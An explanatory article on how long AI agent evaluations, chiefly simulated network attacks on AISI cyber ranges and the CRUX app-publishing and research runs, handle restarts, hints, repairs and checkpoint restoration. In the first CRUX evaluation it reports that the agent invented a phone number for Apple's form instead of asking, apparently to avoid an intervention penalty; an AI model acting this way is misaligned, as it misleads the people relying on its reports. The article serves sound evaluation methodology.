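# Checkpoint restarts and human-assisted continuation in long AI agent evaluations

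## Why long agent runs are continued after they fail

Checkpoint restarts and human-assisted continuation are ways of testing an AI system on a task so long that most attempts stop partway. When an attempt stalls, the evaluators restart the system from a saved or prepared point, give it advice, or fix something broken in the test, and then see how far it gets. This is especially useful in tests of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, because the worst harm usually comes at the end of the task, which a stalled attempt never reaches.

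### Agents and end-to-end runs

The systems under test are agents, each made up of a language model (a program that produces text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) and software that lets it use tools and act over many turns. This software, called the scaffold, consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that calls the model again after each action. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common design, used in a test of network attacks. The model worked in a "ReAct-style" loop, in which it reasoned in writing, called a tool, read the output and reasoned again. Its tools came mostly from Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that includes security-testing programs. A long run produces more text than a model can read at once, so the scaffold condensed older parts of the record during the run. Each run could use up to 100 million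 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The same model may do better or worse in another scaffold, so any result applies to the combination of model and scaffold.

An end-to-end run is one attempt at the whole task, from its ordinary starting point to its goal. The run is unaided if no person restarts it, advises the agent or repairs anything along the way.

Testing whole tasks takes a lot of resources, and for some years evaluators of cyber skills relied mainly on a less demanding test, the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. The agent has to exploit a weakness in a target system and return a hidden string of text, the flag, which a program can easily check. But these challenges leave out parts of a real attack, as Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced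 models. Many of the challenges involve only Linux servers. Every machine can usually connect to every other, and false trails and defensive monitoring are rare. Attacking a corporate network takes a lot of dull exploration and backtracking, and a weakness found in one place may only become useful somewhere else.

Irregular built its benchmark *CyScenarioBench* around complete attack scenarios. It reports that models commonly do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analyzing a network, but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate operational risk. Such tests seem at least as likely to overestimate it, since a model that passes every part separately may still be unable to carry out the attack.

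### "The Last Ones"

AISI built "The Last Ones" (TLO) to test the whole chain. TLO is a cyber range, a simulated network of machines, services and vulnerabilities where people or agents can practice attacks safely. It imitates a company network with four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and must reach sensitive data in a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

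The path has 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones. A milestone is a point of progress that evaluators define before the run and use for scoring or as a place to restart. A stage is the part of the task between one milestone and the next. The range is easy in some respects because it has no active defenders, setting off alerts carries no penalty for the agent, and the designers planted a route to the goal.

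New results on TLO came quickly in 2026. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution, by Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The news site The Decoder then reported two completions by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* raised that count to three and added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then gave results for two Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and run.

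| Model | Average steps, of 32 | Complete solutions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | not stated | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | The Decoder; AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | not stated | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 11 | none reported | UK AISI and CAISI |
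| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 of 10 | UK AISI and CAISI |

With ten attempts per model, chance could easily explain a difference of one completion, but it is less likely to explain the larger differences. By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, the strongest US models, which UK AISI and CAISI did not name, were averaging 28.5 steps.

The first version of Mythos Preview also did much better on tests of individual skills than on a whole task. It succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level CTF challenges but finished TLO in only three of ten attempts.

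By December 2026 AISI had moved on to a harder range. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls and no planted route. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. So stalling halfway through TLO is no longer much of a problem for the strongest models, though it still is for weaker ones. Stalling is likely to return with each new range hard enough to tell the strongest models apart.

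### What an average of 16 steps leaves unknown

Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps out of 32, which does not show that it has half the ability needed for the attack. Ten runs average 16 steps if they all end after step 16, but also if five end after step 8 and five after step 24. If every run ended after step 16, the agent may have tried step 17 and failed, but on a strictly sequential path it never tried the fifteen steps after that. A score sheet still marks those steps as incomplete, just as it would if the agent had tried each one and failed.

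The problem remains when some runs finish. Mythos Preview's ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. Its three complete runs account for 96, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or an average of just under 18 each. Unless those seven varied widely in how far they got, most of the evidence about the last ten steps came from the three complete runs. Kimi K3 completed one run, and by the same calculation its nine unfinished attempts averaged about 15 steps.

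An agent's results on the early steps also don't reliably predict its results on the later ones. The trade publication TechInformed points out that TLO's later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Sixteen steps is therefore probably less than half the work. An agent that reliably completes the early steps might find the later ones far harder, or it might happen to have the specialist knowledge they require.

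A record of an agent's progress may not show why its run stopped. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the progress of GLM-5.2 with that of Opus 4.6. The two advanced together to step 11, where GLM-5.2 stalled. AISI cautioned that the record of progress alone could not show whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for one particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The difference is important for judging danger. If one step is the only obstacle, a person who can do that step, or a slightly better model, might make all the later steps reachable. If the weakness is in long-run planning, an agent helped past step 11 would probably stall again soon after.

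AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", is the clearest case. It concerns operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment, but an attacker has to get through ordinary office IT first. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT sections and did not reach the industrial part, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not show what the first version could have done in the industrial part, because the two versions differ and nobody reported starting the first one there.

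### Underelicitation

Underelicitation means measuring less than a model can do because of how it was tested. It can happen when an obstacle early in a range stalls the agent, so that it never uses abilities it has. It also has more ordinary causes, some of which AISI accepts on purpose. On its shorter cyber tasks, AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold to keep results comparable from year to year, and it says that this understates what models can do. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt, so a reader who saw only the capped result would have mistaken a limit of the token budget for a limit of the model.

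A model that refuses to attack a simulated network also gets a low score, however capable it is, so UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the US models they tested. Testers can also underestimate a model by putting too little effort into testing it. AISI did not tune its setup to the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

Evaluators tend to present their results as lower bounds. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of its December findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI said that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a human steering the agent could raise the scores. Human steering differs from the other two because the person may bring knowledge that the model lacks, whereas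 a larger budget gives the model more room to use what it already has.

### Restarts, hints and repairs

If evaluators end a run when the agent stalls, they learn nothing about how it would have handled the later steps. Similarly, an examiner who fails a cookery candidate for burning the pastry case of a filled tart learns nothing about her fillings.

A restart is a new attempt that begins from a checkpoint or a prepared state. A checkpoint is a saved state of the environment and the agent from which a run can continue. A prepared state is a starting state that people build as if the earlier stages had gone well, like a good pastry case that an examiner gives a candidate in a baking exam so that she can go on from there. If she used a case she had baked in an earlier attempt instead, it would be the equivalent of an agent-reached state, which is one that an agent produced in an earlier run.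 AISI plans something close to a prepared state for the next version of Zero Energy. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that some runs will start outside the simulated network and others already inside it.

A hint is task information that a person or a script gives the agent before or during a run. Ghanem described how AISI used hints of this kind. Between tool calls, the scaffold normally sends the agent a standard prompt to continue with whatever step it judges best, but an expert can suggest something else to try. AISI did this to get a qualitative impression of how close the agent was to solving the challenge, and kept this work separate from its automated scoring.

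Evaluators may also need to repair a faulty test environment. A repair is meant to give the agent no new information about the task. In the Zero Energy tests, Mathur writes, an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs. A separate setup error helped the models by giving them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

Any restart, hint or repair by the evaluators counts as an intervention.

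People in the field use "checkpoint" for three different things. Ghanem uses it for marks along a task that evaluators use to score progress, and TechInformed calls the 32 steps of TLO checkpoints in the same sense. AISI's "newer checkpoint" of Mythos Preview is a later saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Software engineers mean a saved state from which a program can resume. From here on, "checkpoint" has only the engineers' meaning. Scoring marks are called milestones, and saved copies of weights are called model versions.

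All three interventions let evaluators test whether an agent can complete the later steps of a task, but the result no longer shows that it can complete the whole task by itself. If AISI had built a clean copy of TLO with the first 16 steps complete, started Opus 4.6 there, and seen it reach the database, AISI would have learned something about steps that the model had perhaps never attempted. It could even have combined the success rates of the separate stages into an estimate for the whole attack. But the people who built that starting state would have done half the steps themselves, perhaps more neatly than the agent ever would, with every password in place and no false leads in its notes. Their work would account for some of the agent's success, and AISI would need further tests to find out how much.

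## Deciding what to measure and which help to allow

Suppose an agent stalls halfway through a simulated attack on a network, an evaluator suggests where to look for a password, and the agent goes on to reach the database. The run had already failed before the suggestion if the evaluators wanted to know whether the agent could carry out the attack alone, but it may be their most realistic run if they wanted to know what a trained criminal could do with the model. They need to choose the question before the first run, because after seeing the result it is tempting to pick whichever question suits it.

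### Four quantities

The chance of unaided completion is the probability that the agent reaches the goal without intervention. It helps a developer decide how closely people must supervise the agent, and it indicates what a user with no skill could achieve by starting the agent and waiting. Such a user can also make repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Kimi K3 completed TLO in one of ten attempts, which suggests that p is very roughly 0.1. At that rate, ten more attempts would have a 65% chance of including a success. On a defended network the attempts would not be independent, since a failed one might alert the defenders.

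The success rate of a stage is the probability that the agent completes it, given that the earlier stages are complete. Stage rates help a developer decide where to put safeguards and which missing skill to look for in the next model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes a related test called the bottleneck assessment. Experts identify a capability that someone lacks and would need to cause a severe harm, such as the laboratory skill a novice would need to make a biological weapon. The developer then tests whether the model can supply it. If it can, the developer may add safeguards as a precaution or move on to more demanding tests.

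Evaluators can also look for the least help the agent needs to finish the task. This gives an idea of how much expertise a user would need and how far the model is from working alone. An agent that needs one reminder is probably much closer to working alone than one that needs someone to write part of the attack.

The best result with a skilled helper is how far the agent gets when an expert steers it freely. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring such upper bounds because what an agent can do today under favorable conditions may soon be common, and institutions need time to prepare. An expert might have done the job without the agent, so evaluators also need to know how the helper does alone. The Forum's threat simulation assessment includes a similar comparison for novices, who attempt the core steps of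 a simulated attack with and without the model.

These quantities can differ widely for the same agent. For example, an agent might have a 95% chance of completing each of eight stages in a nine-stage attack, but always fail the remaining stage unless someone tells it which server to attack, in which case it always succeeds. Its chance of finishing unaided is zero. With that one sentence of help, it would finish about two runs in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). A developer who saw only the zero might release the model without safeguards, even though almost anyone who knew the right server could use it to complete the attack.

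### Who could help in the threat scenario

A threat scenario describes how some harm might come about, including who causes it and with what resources. As a rule, help is legitimate in a test if somebody in the scenario could give it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, lists cyber offense and loss of control as separate risks. In cyber offense, people use a model to attack, and a skilled person can read the agent's output, notice a mistake, suggest another approach and try again the next day. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. An agent acting alone has no expert to help it unless it persuades or pays one, so if evaluators give it hints, they are no longer measuring what it could do in that scenario.

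Even when an evaluation measures misuse, the helper's skill limits what help is realistic. A novice can tell the agent to keep going but not which weakness to exploit. Similarly, an attacker can restore his own agent to an earlier state but not the victim's network, where passwords may have changed and alarms may already have gone off. A restart that resets both gives the agent an advantage that a real attacker couldn't give it.

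Official guidance supports matching the help to the scenario but leaves the details open. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the Code is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the Code's rules on elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do. Companies that sign must use methods at least as good as the state of the art, minimize underelicitation, and match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the expected use of the model. The examples in the summary are computing power at the time of use, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, further training and prompts, but not human help. The Code defines elicitation as "technical work", which may not cover an expert who makes suggestions during a run. But if a plausible misuser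 has that expertise, a test without it hardly matches the misuser's capabilities.

The Code does describe one sort of attacker in detail, though it does so to set how well companies must protect their own models. The attacker is a group roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. Evaluators could borrow this description. Ten professionals could give an agent hundreds of hints and restarts, so a test that allowed only three hints would probably understate what they could do. But starting the agent from a prepared state inside the target's network would give them access they would first have to gain in a real attack.

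The Frontier Model Forum likewise treats proper elicitation and consistent testing across models as conditions of valid results. These can conflict, because an expert who improvises may elicit the best performance from each model but may also help one model more than another. A comparison between the models would then partly reflect differences in her help.

### Stage results in risk models

A developer or regulator may want an estimate of harm as well as a score. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the expected damage per year from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.

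Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 groups each attempt four attacks a year, and a successful attack costs $2 million. Each attack has five steps. Without AI, attackers have a 50% chance of succeeding at each of four steps and a 10% chance at the remaining one. The chance of completing all five is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.00625, so the 200 attempts produce an average of 1.25 successful attacks and $2.5 million in damage a year. If a model raises the success rate on one of the easier steps from 50% to 90%, the damage rises to $4.5 million. If it raises the rate on the hard step from 10% to 50%, the damage rises to $12.5 million, although both improvements are 40 percentage points. If the hard step comes late in the attack, runs that stall early provide no evidence about the model's success rate on that step, which matters most in this example.

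Experts supply most of the probabilities. They first estimate how often attackers with little or no AI succeed at each step. They then use a model's test results to judge how much the model would raise each probability, giving a most likely value and a range. A Monte Carlo simulation draws many random values from those ranges to produce a range for the total. Murray and colleagues add that a risk model can show which uncertainties matter most, and so where more testing would help. Evaluators could use it to choose which stages to restart from.

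A measured stage rate needs adjusting before it enters the calculation, because it describes an agent in a test environment, while the risk model requires the success rate of an attacker who uses that agent against a real target. The calculation can also count retries twice. If evaluators count a stage as passed when any of ten restarts succeeds, and the model also multiplies by several attempts per attacker, the result may assume more chances than the attacker would have. The steps may also depend on each other, since a group skilled enough for one step is more likely to manage the next. Murray and colleagues point out a similar problem in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Simple ways of combining the probabilities in a safety case often assume, without good reason, that the arguments are independent.

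### Rules to write down before the first run

Once evaluators know what they want to measure and whose help is realistic, they can write rules for the runs. Without rules, they are likely to give another hint to an agent that seems close to succeeding and give up on one that doesn't, which exaggerates the difference between the two. The table gives invented rules for TLO under two scenarios.

| Rule | Agent acting alone | Skilled person misusing the model |
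|---|---|---|
| Who may intervene | One engineer, only to repair faults | The same engineer, and one named expert who reads the agent's logs |
| What counts as stuck | No new milestone in 10 million tokens, or the agent stops by itself | The same |
| Help allowed, in order | None | A prompt to continue; a restart from the last checkpoint; a general hint; a specific hint |
| Budgets | 100 million tokens and three days | The same, plus six interventions and eight hours of the expert's time |
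| When to stop | The agent reaches the goal, gets stuck or uses up a budget | The agent reaches the goal, uses up a budget or stays stuck after a specific hint |

"Stuck" is the hardest term to define. Exploring a network is slow, and an agent that has found nothing for an hour may be about to find something. If the expert steps in too early, she helps the agent past a point it would have passed alone, and it appears weaker than it is. If she waits too long, the agent wastes its budget. A fixed limit on tokens used without reaching a new milestone is crude, but it can be applied the same way to every run.

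Some agents stop on their own with most of their budget left, and the rules should specify whether telling them to continue counts as help. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can improve small language models by further training. According to a note beside GPT-5.5's results there, someone prompted the agent to continue each time it stopped early. Such a prompt supplies persistence that the agent lacked, even though it contains no information about the task.

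Help should start with the least informative kind. Once an agent has received a specific hint, evaluators can't find out in the same run whether a vaguer one would have been enough. This order is essential for measuring the least help an agent needs. It matters less if evaluators only want the best result with a skilled helper, since a real expert would give her best advice at once.

No set of rules covers every accident. When something unforeseen happens, evaluators can record how far the agent has got, decide what to do, and report the result both before and after the exception.

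### The first CRUX evaluation

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is a project that tests agents on long, real-world tasks. In its first evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the publishing process, which required the agent to set up signing certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and deal with its reviewers. Spammers might use an agent that could do all this to flood the store with apps.

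The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The main criterion was whether the app was published in the store. The team also counted interventions and separated the unavoidable ones from those that reflected a limitation of the agent. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. They also told it that it could freely hand over certain obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs, because they feared it would otherwise avoid asking for help even when it should.

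Before the real run, the researchers did two dry runs without submitting anything to Apple and fixed several faults in the scaffold. Setup took about eight hours of work and $50. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, prepare the paperwork and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $991, but only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went on checking for Apple's decision, at first every five minutes. Partway through the wait, the agent began to delegate these checks to subagents and keep shorter memory files without being prompted, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

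The agent made two notable errors. It invented a phone number for Apple's form, from a range reserved for fiction, instead of asking the team for one. It also lost track of the Apple developer account credentials the team had already given it, and asked for help.

Only one intervention, caused by the lost credentials, was avoidable. The essay version of Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues' *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* lists the other four. A person had to log in to the developer account, approve two-factor authentication dialogs that Apple deliberately blocks software from clicking, restart OpenClaw after a crash, and give permission for the final release. The paper describes attributing the crash to infrastructure as a judgment call.

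The team calls the credentials problem avoidable because the agent already had what it needed. A team member suggested that the agent reuse the earlier credentials and complete the two-factor check. The agent searched its memory briefly but never tried to sign in. Instead, it found an access key for Apple's publishing system, still stored where it expected, and used that to resume monitoring the review. The paper concludes that the agent managed its memory poorly but didn't lack the underlying ability. This seems right for the ability to authenticate, but keeping track of credentials over ten days is part of a ten-day task, and an agent that can't do it reliably is less capable of working alone.

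It is also unclear how much the suggestion helped. The agent solved the problem by a different route, so perhaps any reply would have prompted it to resume searching. One run with one reminder can't establish the minimum help needed, and the run wasn't unaided either, because people stepped in five times. It is still good evidence for the scenario the team had in mind, because a spammer could log in and approve the dialogs himself, and would need to build the setup only once. He might well skip the final permission, which the team required to follow Apple's policy.

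The paper suggests that the agent may have invented the phone number to limit its requests for help. Penalizing each intervention rewards this behavior, because an agent that invents an answer scores better than one that asks. The team discovered the invented number only later, by reading the logs.

Partly for that reason, the paper recommends that evaluators analyze and publish their logs. Outsiders still couldn't reproduce the run exactly, but they could check the claims about it and look for things the authors missed. The paper also recommends letting people deal with obstacles incidental to the ability being tested, and recording precisely when, why and how they step in. Without that record, a headline result can exaggerate how much the agent did alone. The essay also asks evaluators to specify what help they allow and how much. They have to do this beforehand, because even a complete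 record of interventions can't show whether they would have been as willing to help another agent.

### The second CRUX evaluation

The second evaluation restricted its experts much more tightly. Kirgis and colleagues took the central research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, again in OpenClaw. Each agent had $3,000 of model usage, plus computing power for experiments, and was asked to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original papers' human authors knew a great deal that would have helped the agents, so the team limited them to three jobs: writing the research question without hinting at promising approaches, helping to set the budgets, and grading the finished paper. The team gave no guidance specific to either question and changed the scaffold only in ways that would suit machine-learning research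 in general.

They still intervened three times. They worked around a fault in OpenClaw that crashed sessions, extended the deadline by 24 hours, and asked for a more readable rewrite because the first drafts were almost impossible to follow.

The agents got the extension after submitting drafts that their own automated reviewer rated below acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues say they wanted an upper bound on performance, which is a sensible aim, but they changed the time budget after seeing the results. The change mattered little in the end, because the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. If a paper had improved enough to be accepted during the extra day, readers would have had to ask whether the agent had succeeded within the original five days.

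Resetting the agents after each crash may have hurt their performance. With each reset, the agent lost the context it had built up and was directed back to its files with a short summary of the error. One run had 14 resets and the other had five. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets affected the outcome, because the two runs produced similarly poor papers. The run with more resets scored lower, but only by one point, and the two runs had different questions and graders.

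They then repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This time, whenever the agent stopped with budget left, a program had another copy of the model review the draft and then restarted the agent with that review, so no researcher had to decide when to restart it. The agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, and its paper had most of the same faults.

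## Saving and restoring a run

After each OpenClaw crash in the second CRUX evaluation, the agent had less information than an agent that had never crashed. An interrupted run is still one experiment only if the agent continues with the same information, environment and remaining budget. Here, resuming means continuing the same attempt after an interruption, while restarting means beginning a new one.

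Evaluators could also discard interrupted runs and start over. This is usually fine for short tasks, but it biases the results for long ones. Longer runs are more likely to crash, so the discarded runs would mostly be the longest.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

The best time to save is between tool calls, when the last command has returned its result and the model hasn't yet chosen the next one. The software pauses the environment, saves it together with the agent's state under one label, and lets the run continue. To resume from a save, it restores the environment, then the agent, and runs some checks before calling the model. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves and restores sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run commands. The system restores the files before it resumes any program, since a program may otherwise act on files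 that don't match its memory.

| What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| **Environment** | |
| Files | The agent looks for scripts or notes that no longer exist |
| Running processes | Servers, background jobs and open connections disappear |
| Virtual machines and network | The agent loses access it had gained, or the addresses in its notes no longer match |
| Accounts and data on outside services | The agent's files disagree with what the services now hold |
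| Clock | Logins expire or deadlines move |
| **Agent** | |
| Transcript | The agent forgets what it has tried |
| Memory files and summaries | A long run loses its early findings |
| Unfinished tool calls | The model can't tell whether its last command ran |
| Spent budget | The agent gets more tokens, money or time than the rules allow |

Outside services are the hardest to restore, because the evaluators don't own them. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that changes records in a remote database and writes a local report about the changes. Restoring the agent's machine to an earlier state removes the report but leaves the database changed. Their system records a compensating action for each change it supports. For a database, it keeps the original rows so it can write them back. No such action exists for an email that someone has already read,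 and the first CRUX team couldn't have rolled back Apple's review. Cyber ranges mostly avoid the problem because they simulate the services inside the range, where evaluators can save them.

Evaluators can easily overlook the clocks when they restore a run. Kerberos, the login system in most Windows networks, by default rejects requests from a machine whose clock is more than five minutes off. In a closed range, evaluators can set every clock back to the saved time, but this doesn't work if the agent also uses real services.

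### Snapshot, archive and replay

A snapshot of the whole machine copies its disk and memory, so programs can resume where they stopped. Dong and colleagues measured two sandbox systems of this kind on software bug-fixing tasks. E2B took 1.07 seconds to save a state and 0.42 seconds to restore it, while CubeSandbox took 0.84 and 0.64 seconds. An evaluator who saves a three-day run once an hour can ignore these delays, but they add up in search methods that save after nearly every action. For this reason, DeltaBox copies only what has changed since the last checkpoint, and it restores a state in about 2 milliseconds.

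In a range like TLO, the harder problem is saving about 20 machines at the same moment. If the snapshots are a few seconds apart, one machine's snapshot may include a connection that another machine hadn't yet opened when it was saved. Some snapshot tools also save only memory, so the disk needs a separate tool. If the scaffold runs outside the sandbox, as it does for the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands, a snapshot of the sandbox doesn't include the transcript.

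An archive of files plus the transcript is smaller and simpler, but both parts are needed. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crab* that chat history alone misses the agent's changes to the operating system. In their tests, recovery from chat history alone was correct only 8% of the time.

The archive described in *RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) holds the task's working folder, the transcript and the facts the agent has discovered. It leaves out running processes, open tool sessions, the project's version history, installed Python environments, and build and cache folders. On the paper's bug-fixing tasks, an archive averaged 14 megabytes and took 4.4 seconds to create and 9.7 seconds to restore. An agent restored from such an archive halfway through TLO could lose its connections into other machines, even though all its notes survived. File copies can also omit small details.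 *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its own run, but its file snapshots don't record empty folders or most file permissions. Missing permissions can matter in a security test, where the whole puzzle may depend on who can read a file.

Akewar and Ranjan also measured how much time a checkpoint saves. They stopped an agent at a chosen step and compared recovery from the checkpoint one step back with recovery from the one before that, or from the beginning if there was no earlier one. The first checkpoint protected 156.5 seconds of work but saved only 100 seconds. A second, taken one step later, protected 41.8 seconds of work and saved no measurable time. They call recovery "a re-derivation rather than a replay", because the agent works out its next steps again. A run resumed from an archive may therefore use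 more of its budget than an uninterrupted run would have. However, these runs had only three or four steps, with about three quarters of the work in the first, so they are weak evidence about long tasks.

Replay starts from a clean environment and runs the recorded commands again. It needs very little storage, but a three-hour training job takes another three hours. The outcome may also differ if a command depends on chance, the time of day or a web page that has since changed. Dong and colleagues tested a method that copied the files back and then replayed the agent's actions. Restoring a state took 14.2 seconds, about half of it spent repeating actions and most of the rest restarting the agent's software.

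Replay also repeats every effect on the outside world. Querying the model again for its earlier decisions would be worse, since it might return different ones. AgentRewind avoids both problems by returning the recorded model responses and tool results instead of calling the model or the tools again. It restores the files separately.

A snapshot is probably the only safe choice for an attack across many machines, where open connections are part of the agent's progress. An archive suits coding and research tasks whose progress is nearly all in files.

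### How ResearchGym resumes its runs

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests whether an agent can beat older methods when given the data and code behind a published machine-learning paper, but not the paper's own method. Rate limits, network failures and machine crashes are almost certain to interrupt some runs of 12 to 24 hours, so the team needed a way to resume them. Each of the three scaffolds they used required its own procedure.

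For RG-Agent, the paper's own scaffold, the software saves the full transcript after every turn. To resume a run, it rebuilds the sequence of messages from the transcript and gives them to the model as its starting state. If the run crashed during a tool call, the transcript ends with a call that has no result, which the software removes because it might confuse the model. It then sends a continuation prompt, and the agent continues from where it stopped.

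If an unfinished call is removed, the agent may find half-written results from a command that no longer appears in its transcript. It might be safer to keep the call and add a note that the crash interrupted it and the outcome is unknown. The wording of the continuation prompt also matters. One of ResearchGym's stock messages tells an agent that thinks it is finished to double-check and improve its work. Every agent can receive that message during a normal run, but sending it only to resumed agents would give them extra advice.

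The transcript can also differ from what was in the model's context when the run stopped. When a conversation approaches 140,000 tokens, RG-Agent has the model write a summary, clears the conversation, and continues from the original task and the summaries. A restored agent should get this shortened context, because the full transcript may not fit and would include details the agent had already lost.

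Claude Code's own resume function didn't work reliably at the time, so the team converted the old transcript to text, cut it to 140,000 characters if necessary, and put it into the prompt of a new session. They found this good enough to continue the work. But 140,000 characters is only about 35,000 tokens of ordinary English, so an agent resumed late in a run could have lost much of its earlier context.

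OpenAI's Codex had a more dangerous fault. After several failed attempts to reach the model, it sometimes opened a new conversation without reporting an error, so the agent lost all its context. The team wrote a program that detected a failed turn followed by a conversation with a new identifier, then shut Codex down and resumed the original conversation.

A resumed run inherits the cost from before the crash, including an estimate for any model call that was in progress. Suppose an agent with a $10 budget has spent $6 when it crashes during a call that costs an estimated 40 cents. It has $3.60 left after resuming. If the counter had reset to zero, the agent could have spent $16.40 in total. The software stores the inherited cost separately from the new session's cost to avoid counting anything twice, and it records which earlier run the new one continues.

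Garikaparthi and colleagues also list reaching the budget limit as a possible cause of interruption. Because a resumed run keeps its earlier costs, a run that reached the limit can continue only if somebody raises it, which changes the rules of the test. The researchers are more lenient about time than money, because they don't count time spent waiting to retry after rate limits. This is reasonable, but an agent with a training job running in the background may get some uncounted computing time while it waits.

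### Checks before the model acts again

Inspect, the evaluation framework from UK AISI, can save checkpoints at set intervals, such as every three turns, if the agent is designed to support it. When a user retries a crashed task, Inspect automatically resumes from the latest checkpoint. If the crash comes two turns after that checkpoint, the agent gets a second chance at those two turns. The advantage is small, but evaluators should keep the lost turns in the log and count them toward the budget. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, warns users of Hawk, its software for running evaluations, that some setup mistakes disable checkpointing without producing an error. It advises them to test checkpointing on a short run before relying on it for several days.

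Restoring a run also requires choosing a checkpoint. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) argues that a saved state isn't necessarily fit to resume from. In its example, an agent saves an approved version of a document, then saves an experimental edit that fails a required check, and then a tool call fails. The newest checkpoint contains the rejected edit, so Zhang and Liu would go back to the approved version.

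In an evaluation, a rejected edit is part of the agent's performance. Going back to a checkpoint before the edit makes sense for someone who wants a good document, but it would help the agent by erasing a mistake it would otherwise have had to find and fix. After a crash that left the task unchanged, evaluators should normally resume from the latest complete checkpoint, including any mistakes in it. Zhang and Liu also show that a wrong choice of checkpoint can go unnoticed when the restoration is exact and the run ends successfully, so the log should record which checkpoint the evaluators used.

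A program can do most of the remaining checks. It can compare the files with saved checksums, confirm that the expected machines and processes respond, compare the clocks, and add up the budget already spent. It should also confirm that the last action in the transcript matches the last change in the environment. The agent's logins are safer to test in a spare copy of the environment, since a test login might trigger an alert or leave a trace that the agent later finds.

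Some problems show up only once the agent is working again. An agent that has lost context tends to search the same places again or ask for information it already had. Repeated login errors right after resuming suggest that login sessions expired during the outage. The evaluators can renew sessions that would have lasted through an uninterrupted run and record that they did so, but the agent should have to log in again if the sessions would have expired anyway. The easiest way to spot a budget that was reset is to add up the usage from before and after every restart and compare the total with the limit.

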